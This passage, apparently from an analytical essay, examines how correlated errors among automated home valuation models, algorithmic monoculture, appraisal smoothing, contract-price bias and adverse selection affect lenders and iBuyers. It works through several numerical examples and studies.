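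Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) ran a similar test with newer methods in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*. Li and Sarna work for the reinsurer Munich Re and Lin for the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, and insurers have an interest in knowing whether many customers' models could fail together. The three researchers trained several kinds of model to predict the median house value in 16,512 California districts, then tested them on another 4,128. The errors of every pair of models were positively correlated. Random forests, gradient-boosted trees and a more flexible form of regression had very similar errors. Two neural networks had errors similar to each other's and to those of plain linear regression.

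They then trained eight gradient-boosted models, each missing a different input. The models' errors still correlated moderately to strongly. Errors were especially similar among the four models that lacked housing age, number of rooms, population or number of households. Companies that buy slightly different data sets may therefore make similar errors if they share the inputs that matter most. The experiment is limited because it used district median values, which average out most of what makes individual houses hard to price. Li and colleagues also assigned districts to training and testing at random, so the results can't show whether the models would miss a fall in prices together.

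No one appears to have published a measurement of the error correlation between today's commercial AVMs. Anyone with several AVMs' estimates and the sale prices for the same homes could calculate it in an afternoon, and testing companies have that data. Mercury Network's *OptiVal AVM Validation* describes continuous side-by-side tests of 21 AVMs. AVMetrics, another independent tester, reports that its clients include almost all the AVM developers in the United States.

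The closest substitute is a letter from AVMetrics (2021) to the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. AVMetrics counted at least 25 commercial AVMs for homes and reported that none was the most accurate everywhere. In Los Angeles County, it divided homes into nine categories by type and price. Four AVMs made the list of preferred models in six categories, and none made it in all nine. In Fairfax County, Virginia, no AVM made the list in more than five.

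AVMetrics also looked at the 129,000 homes about which the best AVM in one study was least confident. The second-best AVM gave high-confidence estimates for about 38,000 of them (29%), and those estimates tested well, so the two models don't fail on exactly the same homes. But it gave no high-confidence estimates for the other 71%, which suggests that many homes are hard for both. These results don't show whether the two models tend to be wrong in the same direction.

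According to National Mortgage Professional's *Moody's Warns of RMBS Risks Tied to AVMs* (2019), the rating agency Moody's was concerned that AVM providers differ in their models and access to data, so a mortgage security relying on several AVMs could contain inconsistent valuations. Inconsistency makes a pool of loans harder to rate, but it also means that some of the errors in the pool will probably cancel.

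Studies in other fields offer rough comparisons. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) reports that the errors of different statistical models predicting how much work a software project will take correlated at between 0.54 and 0.97. In the one data set of four that also contained estimates made by people, the models' errors correlated with each other at 0.92 on average, but with the people's errors at only 0.31 to 0.34. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models. A value of 0.8 for AVMs that share most of their data is therefore plausible, but it is still an assumption. An appraiser who visits the house may well be a more independent check than another AVM.

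### How lenders choose between AVMs

Many lenders use several AVMs in a cascade, a ranked list that the software works through until one AVM returns an acceptable estimate, so the estimates are not averaged. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Understanding AVM Cascades for Compliance and Efficiency*, most cascades have three AVMs for each set of rules, such as the rules for a county, and lenders should rank the models by testing them side by side.

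A cascade gives a lender some protection, because different AVMs will rank first in different counties and their biases can partly cancel across the loan book. Within one county, though, most estimates may come from whichever AVM ranks first. Lenders that test the same 20 or so models against the same sales will also tend to rank them the same way, so many of the county's loans end up depending on one model even though each lender's choice is sensible.

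AVMetrics proposed going further, with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which each have their own AVM, sharing one table of the best AVM for each kind of home when they waive appraisals. (AVMetrics makes such tables, so it stands to benefit.) Part of its reasoning was that a lender can currently submit a loan to both companies and deliver it to the one whose AVM has overvalued the house.

Disagreement between AVMs makes that kind of shopping profitable. If two AVMs have unrelated 7% errors and a lender always uses the higher estimate, its estimates will be about 4% too high on average. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the average overestimate falls below 2%. A single shared table would end the shopping, but a flaw in a county's top-ranked AVM would then affect both companies' loans there.

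### When a more accurate algorithm leads to worse decisions

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share components. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even without a shock like crop disease, and even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

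In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates through its own interviews, whose errors are unrelated to the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

Take a simplified case with two good candidates and one bad one. Interviews rank the bad candidate first 20% of the time, second 40% of the time and last 40% of the time. The algorithm never ranks the bad candidate first, and ranks them second 55% of the time and last 45% of the time. Since each firm is equally likely to choose first or second, its chance of hiring a good candidate is:

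| | Other firm interviews | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm interviews | 74% | 70% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 89% | 72.5% |

Each firm improves its chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 72.5% chance of a good hire, compared with 74% if both had kept interviewing. With the algorithm, the firm that chooses first always hires well, but the other has to take the second name on the same list and hires well only 45% of the time. If both firms interview, the one that chooses second makes a fresh judgment and hires well 68% of the time.

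The harm would disappear if the algorithm were slightly better. If it ranked the bad candidate last half the time instead of 45% of the time, each firm would have a 75% chance of a good hire, and the algorithm would be the better choice for everyone.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm causes this problem, provided two conditions hold. When two independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking, because more of the good candidates are then left.

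These conditions hold in several standard models of ranking errors, but not all. In one common model, sharing an algorithm has no effect, so each firm should use the most accurate ranking available. In another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its competitor than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total quality of the hires was about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human judgment. A loss that small would be very hard to notice in real hiring data, and the researchers point out that such effects could persist without anyone realizing.

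*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes a larger model, by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, in which many candidates compete for a smaller number of jobs at many firms and prefer some firms to others. If each firm uses a different algorithm, and the algorithms are equally accurate but have unrelated errors, then under certain assumptions the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100% as the number of firms grows. This is because a candidate needs a high enough score from only one firm, and with many scores a better candidate's highest score will almost always beat a weaker candidate's. If all the firms share one imperfect algorithm, adding more firms does not improve hiring in this way.

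### The case for sharing one algorithm

Raghavan, who helped to start this line of research, and the philosopher Brian Hedden now argue that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics believe. The most common objection to monoculture is that anyone a shared algorithm scores badly will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without jobs depends on the number of jobs. If three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, one candidate misses out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-third chance of missing out either way, in 2 of the 6 possible rankings when the firms share one and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs when each firm has its own.

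They also see a practical advantage in monoculture. An investigator can directly check a single algorithm for discrimination if it makes all the decisions. When dozens of algorithms interact, the outcome also depends on which firm hires first, and the cause of an unfair result is much harder to find.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms can together contain more information than one. But they propose combining the algorithms into a single ensemble, for example by averaging their scores, and having everyone use it. Such an ensemble can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. They admit that it may not be feasible. Competing AVM vendors would have to let customers pool their estimates, though lenders that already buy several vendors' estimates for a cascade could average them now.

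*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the damage. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) When each firm chooses its own source of advice, the total value of the people hired is always at least half of what the best possible arrangement would achieve. The result covers any number of firms and any number of sources, private or shared.

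The proof compares the actual hires with those in the best arrangement, where each firm hires a particular person. In reality, another firm may already have hired that person by the time the firm's turn comes. If the people lost this way account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the actual hires are worth at least half of it, because they include those people. Otherwise, most of that value is still available when each firm's turn comes, so a firm could do about as well as in the best arrangement by switching to the advice it uses there. If no firm wants to switch, the firms together must already be getting at least half of the best total.

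Kleinberg and colleagues consider this reassuring. The worst case, losing half the value, would be terrible in most businesses, but the losses in the 2021 examples were 4% or less. The guarantee holds only if each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the sources are badly biased, the loss has no limit.

### From hiring to house prices

The hiring models support the idea that the most accurate AVM for each lender isn't necessarily the best choice for all lenders together. Lenders as a group benefit when their errors are independent, but no single lender takes that benefit into account. The size of the effect in hiring doesn't carry over to valuation, because pricing a house differs from ranking candidates in several ways.

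Hiring models rank applicants, so an error that raises every score by the same percentage has no effect in them. If an AVM overvalues every house in Phoenix by 5%, the order of the houses doesn't change, but an iBuyer relying on those estimates would overpay for every house it bought. The hiring models therefore leave out the common error that matters most when a market turns.

The guarantee that firms keep at least half the value also fails for house buyers, because it assumes that no hire has negative value, and a company can easily lose money on a house. Kleinberg and Raghavan found that when a bad choice can cost more than it brings in, a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into an overall loss. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that different sources of advice make unrelated errors, but AVMs built on the same sales almost certainly make related ones.

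The objection about being shut out everywhere is stronger in lending than in hiring, because employers have a fixed number of jobs but a lender can approve everyone who meets its standard. Suppose a homeowner needs an estimate of at least $400,000 to refinance, and each AVM has a 10% chance of wrongly coming in below that. Three lenders using AVMs with unrelated errors will all turn the owner down one time in a thousand, compared with one time in ten if they share one AVM. But unrelated errors are worse for the lenders when the house is really worth less than $400,000. If each AVM has a 10% chance of wrongly valuing it at $400,000 or more, at least one of the three lenders will approve the owner about 27% of the time when the errors are unrelated, compared with 10% when they share an AVM.

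The ensemble proposal carries over best, and its effect on a market can be calculated. Suppose five lenders each hold mortgages on $3 billion of homes, and there are five AVMs. Each AVM's citywide bias has a spread of 2.2%, and the biases are unrelated.

| Arrangement | Typical error for one lender | Typical combined error for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Each lender uses a different AVM | $66 million | $150 million |
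| All use the average of the five AVMs | $30 million | $150 million |
| All use the same AVM | $66 million | $330 million |

Averaging the five AVMs leaves the combined error no larger than if each lender used its own, and it cuts each lender's error by more than half. On these assumptions, Hedden and Raghavan are right that a well-built monoculture can be better than variety. The key assumption is that the AVMs' biases are unrelated. If all five miss the same fall in prices by the same amount, the combined error is about $330 million under all these arrangements.

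## How human appraisals lag and smooth market prices

Human valuers missed turns in the market together long before lenders had software that could do the same. Appraised values lag changes in market prices and understate them, a pattern economists call appraisal smoothing. Most of the research covers offices, shops, warehouses and apartment blocks, because pension funds and other large owners value them regularly and report the results. Houses are usually appraised only when someone applies for a mortgage, and the lag in their appraisals takes a somewhat different form.

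### Why an appraiser moves only part of the way

Suppose an appraiser valued a building at $4 million last year and now has to value it again. A similar building has just sold for $3.6 million. Prices may have fallen by 10%, or that seller may have been desperate. A cautious appraiser will settle somewhere between the two figures, and the standard model of smoothing treats the result as a weighted average:

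new appraisal = K × current evidence + (1 − K) × previous appraisal

K ranges from 0 to 1. If K is 1, the appraiser ignores last year's value. If K is 0.5, the new appraisal is $3.8 million.

Quan and Quigley (1991), in *Price Formation and the Appraisal Function in Real Estate Markets*, showed that this caution can be the best policy. In their model, buyers and sellers trade rarely and know little about each other's options, so each sale price is a noisy signal of market value. The appraiser, who has seen many sales, has to judge how much of the latest price reflects a change in the market and how much is particular to that sale.

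The best weight depends on how unreliable each source is. Let p be the typical error from assuming that last year's value still holds, and e the typical error from using current evidence alone. If the two errors are unrelated, the variance of the new appraisal's error is K²e² + (1 − K)²p², which is smallest when

K = p² / (p² + e²)

If the previous estimate and the value implied by recent sales each have a 6% error, the best weight on the sales (K) is 0.5, and the appraisal's error falls to 4.2%. Recent sales are a worse guide to the value of an unusual building. If their error is 12%, the best K drops to 0.2 and the appraisal's error is 5.4%. A good appraiser should therefore adjust estimates most slowly where sales evidence is weakest.

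### The same caution across thousands of buildings

An index averages many appraisals, so the random variation in individual sale prices mostly cancels out. The average of the current evidence is therefore very accurate, and the best K (the weight on current evidence) for the index would be close to 1. But each appraiser has already applied a K of 0.5 to a single building, so every appraisal leaves out half of the market's move, and averaging the appraisals can't restore it.

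Suppose prices fall 10% in one year and then stay flat. With annual appraisals and a K of 0.5, the $4 million building's value goes like this:

| Appraisal | Market value | Appraised value | Fall recorded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $4.00 million | $4.00 million | 0% |
| First after the fall | $3.60 million | $3.80 million | 5% |
| Second | $3.60 million | $3.70 million | 7.5% |
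| Third | $3.60 million | $3.65 million | 8.75% |

An investor who sees only the appraisals will conclude that prices fell gradually over three years. On average, appraisals reflect news after a lag of (1 − K)/K appraisals, where K is the weight each appraisal gives to new market evidence. Here the lag is one year.

Smoothing also makes property look safer than it is. If r is the true change in value in one year and a is the change in the appraisal, the model gives

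a = K × r + (1 − K) × last year's a

If true changes are unrelated from year to year, the variances of the two parts add up. The variance of a is the same every year, so it appears on both sides:

Var(a) = K² × Var(r) + (1 − K)² × Var(a)

Collecting the Var(a) terms leaves K(2 − K) × Var(a) = K² × Var(r), and so

Var(a) = K/(2 − K) × Var(r)

When K is 0.5, the recorded variance is one third of the true variance, so a market with a true standard deviation of 10% a year appears to have one of 5.8%.

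Lai and Wang (1998), in *Appraisal Smoothing*, objected that results like this depend on their assumptions, and showed that appraisal data can even have a higher variance than true returns. Noise can cause this, and the formula ignores it by treating the current evidence as exact. At a K of 0.5, fresh errors in each year's evidence add a third of their variance to the variance of the recorded changes. If the market typically moves 5% a year and the evidence for one building is typically off by 10%, the building's appraisals will move by about 6.5% a year. A single building's appraisal history can therefore be more volatile than the market, even though the average of thousands is smoother than the market.

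### Lag without a cautious appraiser

An index can lag even if every valuation in it is accurate. Suppose a 2025 index averages valuations from every month of the year, and prices drop 10% at the end of June. Only the valuations from the second half of the year reflect the drop, so the 2025 average falls by 5% and the 2026 average by the other 5%. Using valuations from a whole period to represent a single moment is called temporal aggregation.

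Geltner (1993), in *Temporal Aggregation in Real Estate Return Indices*, found that averaging property values over the year makes an annual index understate variance by one third and beta by one half. Beta measures how strongly an asset's returns move with a benchmark, usually the stock market. If news arrives when a fraction u of the year has passed, a share 1 − u of its effect appears in this year's change in the index and a share u in next year's. The average of 1 − u over the year is one half, so the index shows half the true beta. The average of (1 − u)² + u² is two thirds, so it shows two thirds of the true variance.

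A higher K corrects for an appraiser's caution but does not reduce temporal aggregation, which also affects indices built directly from sale prices. Geltner gives hedonic and repeat-sales indices as examples, and AVMs use these methods to bring old sales up to date.

Some of the delay blamed on appraisers comes from the index. Marcato and Mushi (2014), in *Investors Behaviour and Price Discovery*, report that earlier studies estimated the weight appraisers place on the old value at 0.5 to 0.9, which would mean that appraisals need four to eight quarters to catch up. In a sample of commercial properties with frequent valuations, the correlation between one period's return and the next was only about 0.15. Marcato and Mushi attribute part of the gap to shifts in the market's average growth rate. If prices rise steadily for five years and then fall for two, each quarter's change will resemble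 the last even when every appraisal is up to date, so a model that assumes a constant average will overstate smoothing. *Smoothing, Nonsynchronous Appraisal and Cross-Sectional Aggregation in Real Estate Price Indices* (2005) presents a model that separates smoothing from the effect of appraising different buildings on different dates.

### Whether appraisers' errors cancel

Edelstein and Quan (2006), in *How Does Appraisal Smoothing Bias Real Estate Returns Measurement?*, compared appraisals of commercial properties with the corresponding sales and found that the appraisals understated both the average return and its variance. After correction, both looked much like those of stocks. Smoothing of individual properties need not distort an index, because the errors may offset each other if some appraisers react too slowly and others too strongly, but in this sample they did not.

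Cannon and Cole (2011), in *How Accurate Are Commercial Real Estate Appraisals?*, measured appraisal errors over two complete cycles. They used 7,214 sales between 1984 and 2010 by large investors who report to NCREIF, an industry body that publishes an appraisal-based index. For almost half of the sales in their initial data, the last recorded appraisal equaled the sale price because managers had entered the price of the pending deal. Cannon and Cole therefore used the appraisal from one quarter earlier.

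The typical appraisal was more than 12% above or below the later sale price. Across a whole portfolio, where errors in opposite directions partly cancel, the average gap was still 4 to 5%. That average understates the gap an investor selling in a single year can face, because overvaluation in bad years offsets undervaluation in good ones. Among properties valued by an outside appraiser, sale prices averaged 16.2% above the appraisal in 2006 and 20.2% below it in 2008.

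Some of that gap is probably real price movement between the appraisal and the sale. Cannon and Cole adjusted for such movement, but used growth rates drawn largely from appraisals, which understate it. The direction of the errors is harder to dismiss, since sale prices were above appraisals in both booms and below them in both slumps. Five market-wide measures, including construction costs and the number of sales, accounted for more than half of the quarterly variation in the average error. In terms of the portfolio correlation formulas, commercial appraisers had a substantial common error, which was largest when prices moved fastest.

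### Undoing the smoothing

Appraisal records are still useful for measuring risk if analysts correct for smoothing, as Geltner (1991), in *Smoothing in Appraisal-Based Returns*, concluded. The usual correction, called desmoothing, runs the standard model backward:

true change = [recorded change − (1 − K) × previous recorded change] / K

In the earlier example the appraisals fell by 5% of the original value and then by 2.5%. With the right K of 0.5, the formula gives a 10% fall in the first year and no change in the second, which is what happened. An analyst who guesses a K of 0.25 instead gets a 20% fall in the first year and a 5% recovery in the second.

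Similar mistakes occur with real data. *Robust Desmoothed Real Estate Returns* (Delfim and Hoesli, 2020) compared NCREIF's appraisal index with an index of sale prices for American commercial property from 1984 to 2018. The standard deviation of quarterly returns was 2.07% for appraisals and 4.32% for sales. The classic correction raised the appraisal figure to more than 8%, with implausible swings in the early 1990s and in 2008. Delfim and Hoesli then added a filter that shrinks unlikely values toward the recent average, which lowered the figure to 5.09%.

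In the portfolio of stocks, bonds and property with the best return relative to risk, property's share was 73% using the appraisal index, 38% using sale prices and 21% using a common version of the desmoothed figures.

That version assumes a K of 0.2 per quarter, or an average lag of a year. If the index of sale prices is right, the variance formula implies a K of about 0.37 and a lag of less than two quarters. The estimate is rough because the sales index is itself noisy, but it is consistent with Marcato and Mushi's view that the usual models exaggerate how slow appraisers are.

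### Old comparable sales in home appraisals

Mortgage appraisals lag the market because they rely on past sales of comparable homes. The appraiser has usually never valued the house before, so the lag doesn't come from averaging with a previous appraisal. *Underutilization of Appraisal Time Adjustments*, by the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, reports that comparable sales are typically six months old at the time of the appraisal. At the rates of price growth in FHFA's data, appraisers should have raised the prices of these sales by about 2.5 to 9%. For most of the period studied, they adjusted fewer than 10% of comparable sales for the passage of time, and even in 2021 they adjusted only about a quarter.

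The effect showed up when prices jumped. From 2013 to 2020, 7% to 9% of appraisals for home purchases were below the contract price, the price the buyer and seller had agreed on. The share rose to 15% in 2021 and was 12% in 2022.

In *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals*, FHFA researchers Doerner and Susin (2024) examined nearly a million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2023. They found that appraisers adjusted comparable sales prices for market changes since the sale too rarely and by too little. The adjustments raised the appraisal to the contract price in about half of the cases where it would otherwise have fallen short. Appraisers made them less often in mostly Black and mostly Hispanic neighborhoods, and Doerner and Susin estimate that this accounts for as much as 67% of the extra underappraisal in Black neighborhoods and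 49% in Hispanic ones.

The Appraisal Institute, the main professional body for appraisers, rejected the study in *Time Adjustment Research Contains Multiple Flaws* (2024). It called the flaws serious and accused the researchers of misrepresenting the appraisal process and demonizing the profession over racial bias. The low number of time adjustments is hard to dispute because it comes from the appraisers' own forms. But judgment is needed to decide how many they should have made, since a sale from last month in a quiet market needs none.

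### Appraisals that match the contract price

Unlike appraisers of unsold office buildings, an appraiser valuing a home for a purchase mortgage also receives the sales contract, including the price. Eriksen, Fout and colleagues studied 6.5 million such appraisals from 2013 to 2017, including those for loans that never went through, in *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*. The appraisal exactly equaled the contract price in 29.4% of cases and was below it in less than 8%. For the same homes, Fannie Mae's AVM was below the contract price 46.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an unbiased estimate.

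The forms show where the difference arose. Appraisers reported about 34 possible comparable sales for a typical home and used about four:

| Valuation | Share at or above the contract price |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae's AVM | 54% |
| Average price of the chosen comparable sales | 70% |
| Average after adjusting for differences between homes | 75% |
| Final appraised value | 92% |

The last step is the most revealing, because appraisers had already adjusted the prices for differences between the homes and only had to decide how much weight to give each one. In 69% of the cases where a simple average of the adjusted prices was below the contract price, they gave the higher prices enough weight to reach it. When the average was already high enough, they almost never chose weights that brought the appraisal below the contract price.

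Appraisers may have known about improvements, such as a new kitchen, that were missing from the AVM's data. An earlier study, *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016), avoided this problem by comparing two appraisals of each of 8,533 foreclosed homes owned by Fannie Mae. One appraiser valued the home before it went on sale. Within six months, after a buyer had signed a contract, a second appraiser valued the unaltered home for the buyer's lender. Adjusted for local price changes, the second appraisal was 4.2% higher on average. It matched the contract price exactly 19.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the first appraisal, when the appraiser could not have known the price.

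The two appraisers often disagreed about the house itself. They rated its condition differently 44% of the time, and their measurements of its living area differed by more than 1% in 59% of cases. Foreclosed homes are harder to judge than most, but 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals showed the same clustering at the contract price.

An appraiser following Quan and Quigley's reasoning should give the contract price some weight, because it is the newest evidence of the house's value. But that reasoning would lower high valuations as readily as it raised low ones, and appraisers mostly raised low ones. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and colleagues (2018), in *Appraising Home Purchase Appraisals*, attribute this pattern to incentives. A low appraisal can force the buyer to renegotiate, find more cash or give up the purchase, and the appraiser may face demands to reconsider. An appraisal that repeats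 the contract price gives the lender little new information. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu (2024), in *Attribute misreporting and appraisal bias*, identify another source of bias in the features that appraisers record for the homes they compare.

The contract price probably also hides much of the lag, because an appraisal that follows a newly agreed price moves with the market even if its comparable sales are old. *Appraisals, Transaction Incentives, and Smoothing*, a study of 3.7 million repeat transactions on mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, found that home appraisals from 1975 to 1993 were systematically higher than purchase prices but not generally smoother.

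In Doerner and Susin's data, appraisers mainly adjusted old sales for rising prices when the appraisal would otherwise have come in below the contract price. If they behave the same way when prices fall, they will have little reason to adjust old sales down, since those sales already support the contract price. Doerner and Susin couldn't test this, because prices rose through most of the period they studied.

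### How much of the lag an AVM inherits

An AVM that calculates each estimate from sales, without averaging in the previous estimate, avoids the delay in the standard model. Old valuations can still affect it through other inputs, such as the tax assessments that Zillow uses. The age of the sales is a larger problem. FHFA (2026) scheduled its July 2026 house price index for release on 29 September, and this delay adds to the weeks between agreeing a price and closing the sale. Recalculating an estimate corrects its market level only if newer sales or listings are available.

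Suppose prices are falling by 1% a month. The size of the lag depends on how each valuer treats old prices:

- An appraiser who uses comparable sales from six months ago without adjusting them will be about 6% too high.
- An AVM that brings every sale up to the level of the newest data, which is two months old, will be about 2% too high.
- An owner who orders annual appraisals with a K of 0.5 will be about 12% too high just after each appraisal, once the fall has gone on for several years.

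An AVM that pools a year of sales without a good time adjustment loses most of its advantage. Frequent updating can remove the delay between valuations, but not the delay in the data.

More sales per period make valuations more accurate because valuers can rely less on old sales, which reduce noise but are out of date. *Considerations in the Design & Construction of Investment Real Estate Research Indices* (Geltner and Ling, 2006) gives an example in which sale prices vary by 10% around market value and the market typically moves 2.5% per period. An appraiser who sees one comparable sale per period does best by averaging the latest seven, with a typical error of 5.1%. An index that averages the values from 35 such appraisers each period is off by 3.5%, almost entirely because of the lag. A regression that pools the same 35 sales needs only the current period's data, so it has no lag and its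 error is 1.7%.

These figures apply to the overall market level, not to individual houses, and they assume that homes are interchangeable and sale prices are known immediately. Neither assumption holds for a county-wide AVM. In a slump, fewer homes sell, so older sales become more useful, but prices also change faster, so those sales become more misleading. Even the best compromise can then have more random error and more error from outdated prices.

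Evidence from actual valuations supports this, but only indirectly. Delfim and Hoesli's index of sale prices, which came from a hedonic model for most of their period, had swings about twice as large as those in the appraisal index. That comparison covers commercial property, where owners often reused an old value instead of getting a new appraisal. For houses, the errors that Glennon and colleagues found in 2010 suggest that methods based on past sales can also miss a crash.

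Fannie Mae's AVM was much less likely than its appraisers to land just above the contract price, but only 41% of its estimates were within 5% of that price, compared with 89% of appraisals. Since the appraisers had seen the price, these figures are weak evidence of which was more accurate. A fair test would compare current AVMs with appraisers who don't know the price, on the same homes, through a sharp fall in the market. Researchers don't appear to have published one. Until they do, the main doubt is about refinances in a falling market, where there is no contract price to follow and both appraisers and AVMs depend on sales from before the fall.

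## Why sellers accept the offers that are too high

An iBuyer can lose money even when its estimates are right on average, because owners decide which offers become purchases. An owner who gets a low offer can list the house with an agent instead, while an owner who gets a high one has good reason to accept. This is adverse selection, in which better-informed sellers accept mainly the offers that are too high. Unrelated errors cancel across 10,000 houses only if the company buys the houses it undervalued as well as those it overvalued, and adverse selection leaves it with too few of the undervalued ones.

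### Estimates that are right on average

Suppose every house in a town is worth exactly 100 and an iBuyer plans to pay 95. Its AVM overvalues half the houses by 8 and undervalues the other half by 8, so the company offers either 103 or 87. The offers average 95, as planned. Fees aside, most owners would give up as much as 3 to avoid months of viewings, so they will sell for 97 or more.

If every owner refuses any offer below 97, the company buys only the houses for which it offered 103. It planned to make 5 on each house but loses 3.

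Some owners are in a hurry, or don't check what the house would fetch elsewhere. Suppose a quarter of them accept any offer. Out of 1,000 owners, 500 get an offer of 103 and all of them sell. The other 500 get an offer of 87, and 125 of those sell. The average price paid is

(500 × 103 + 125 × 87) / 625 = 99.8

The company loses almost its whole margin even though the AVM is unbiased. If the AVM's errors were half as large, the offers would be 99 or 91 and the company would pay 97.4 on average. If the company instead cut every offer by 8, it would pay 87 on average, but only 250 owners would sell instead of 625.

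Now add a common error that raises every estimate by 5. The offers become 108 or 92, the same owners accept, and the average price paid rises by the full 5, to 104.8. Larger common errors also change how many houses the company buys:

| Common error | Offers | Owners who sell, out of 1,000 | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 103 or 87 | 625 | 99.8 |
| 5 too high | 108 or 92 | 625 | 104.8 |
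| 10 too high | 113 or 97 | 1,000 | 105 |
| 10 too low | 93 or 77 | 250 | 85 |

If the AVM is 10 too high one month and 10 too low the next, its error averages zero. But the company buys four times as many houses in the month when it overpays, so it pays an average of 101 per house.

Competition makes this worse when the competitors' errors are unrelated. Suppose two companies independently offer either 103 or 87, and owners ask both and consider only the higher offer. Three-quarters of owners now have an offer of 103, and the average price paid rises from 99.8 to 101.8. If both companies used the same AVM, their offers would be identical and the average would stay at 99.8. Sharing a model therefore protects the companies from owners who shop around, but a common error makes both overpay in the same month.

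### Signs of adverse selection in sales records

Buchak and colleagues looked for this pattern in deeds and listings from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, a suburb of Atlanta. Deeds name the buyer, but iBuyers often buy through subsidiaries, such as OD Arizona D LLC, which is registered at Opendoor's address. So they searched for names linked to Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin, and found about 6,000 iBuyer purchases among nearly 900,000 sales.

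People who sold to iBuyers were about 27 percentage points less likely than other sellers to have listed the house. Few turned to an iBuyer as a last resort. Less than 0.5% of the houses iBuyers bought had failed to sell through a listing in the previous year, compared with 2% of the houses other buyers bought.

Resale prices are evidence against the idea that unrecorded faults explain the iBuyers' 3.6% purchase discount. A house with a hidden fault should have been cheap both when iBuyers bought it and when they resold it, but iBuyers sold houses for 1.6% more than other sellers got for houses with the same recorded features. Renovation seems unlikely to explain the higher resale prices, since iBuyers' listings mentioned it less often than ordinary ones did. Part of the resale premium came from iBuyers asking for 2.3% more than ordinary sellers did and waiting longer for a buyer.

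The purchase discount and the resale premium together account for most of the spread between the iBuyers' buying and selling prices. Rising prices added little. iBuyers earned 6.6 percentage points a year more than individuals who bought similar houses at the same time, and about 5 of those points came from buying below the local price level and selling above it. The spread averaged 4.9% per house with a standard deviation of 6.4%, so iBuyers resold many houses for less than they had paid. By 2018 the purchase discount had narrowed to 2.7% and the resale premium to 0.5%.

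To see how much iBuyers relied on recorded data, Buchak and colleagues ran a hedonic regression on each group of sales, with a separate price level for each zip code in each quarter. It explained 83% of the variation in the prices iBuyers paid and 80% of the variation in their resale prices, but only 68% in sales without an iBuyer. They conclude that other buyers also take into account things the records leave out, such as a view or a badly kept house next door. Sellers know about those things too, which exposes iBuyers to adverse selection.

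This comparison is weaker than it looks. With house features alone, the regression explained 48% of the variation in iBuyers' purchase prices and 52% of the variation in other sales in the zip codes where iBuyers were most active. Giving each zip code its own price level raised these figures to 67.5% and 59.3%, and letting that level change every quarter raised them to 83% and 67%. Part of the closer fit for iBuyers probably comes from estimating so many separate price levels from only about 6,000 purchases.

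iBuyers' choice of houses is better evidence. The researchers used sales from 2006 to 2012, before any iBuyer existed, to work out which kinds of house a hedonic model prices badly, such as old houses and those on large lots. In 2018, when iBuyers made about 5% of purchases, a house with an expected pricing error 10 percentage points larger was 0.8 percentage points less likely to go to an iBuyer. iBuyers also favored houses that sell quickly, and bought none with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. Owners of slow-selling houses were the least likely to get a quick cash offer, though they presumably wanted one most.

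When iBuyers did buy hard-to-price houses, they held them longer and earned less on them than other sellers did on similar houses. This is the closest the records come to showing adverse selection, but the evidence is indirect because deeds record only the offers that owners accepted. A direct test would compare accepted offers with refused ones and check what the houses later sold for when owners refused. Only the companies have data on the refused offers.

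### The search model

Sales records can't show how an iBuyer would have done with a slower process or a worse AVM, so Buchak and colleagues built a mathematical model of a housing market and used it to simulate those cases.

Households in the model live in houses that suit them until a change, such as a new job, makes them want to move. They can own only one house at a time, so they must sell before they buy. Half the households are impatient, meaning they lose more than the patient half by staying where they are. A household can list its house and wait for a buyer, or sell to an iBuyer, which closes the deal in 15 days.

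Some houses have a hidden fault that costs money to repair. The owner knows about it. An ordinary buyer's inspection always finds it, so an owner who lists the house ends up paying for the repair. The iBuyer gets only a quick signal that the house is good or bad, and the signal is sometimes wrong. An owner accepts the iBuyer's offer if

value of selling now at that price + personal liking for iBuyers > value of listing − repair cost

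A repair cost makes listing less attractive, so owners of faulty houses accept more readily. For each signal, the iBuyer chooses the offer with the highest expected profit:

expected profit = average over all owners of [chance of accepting × (resale value − offer − repair cost)]

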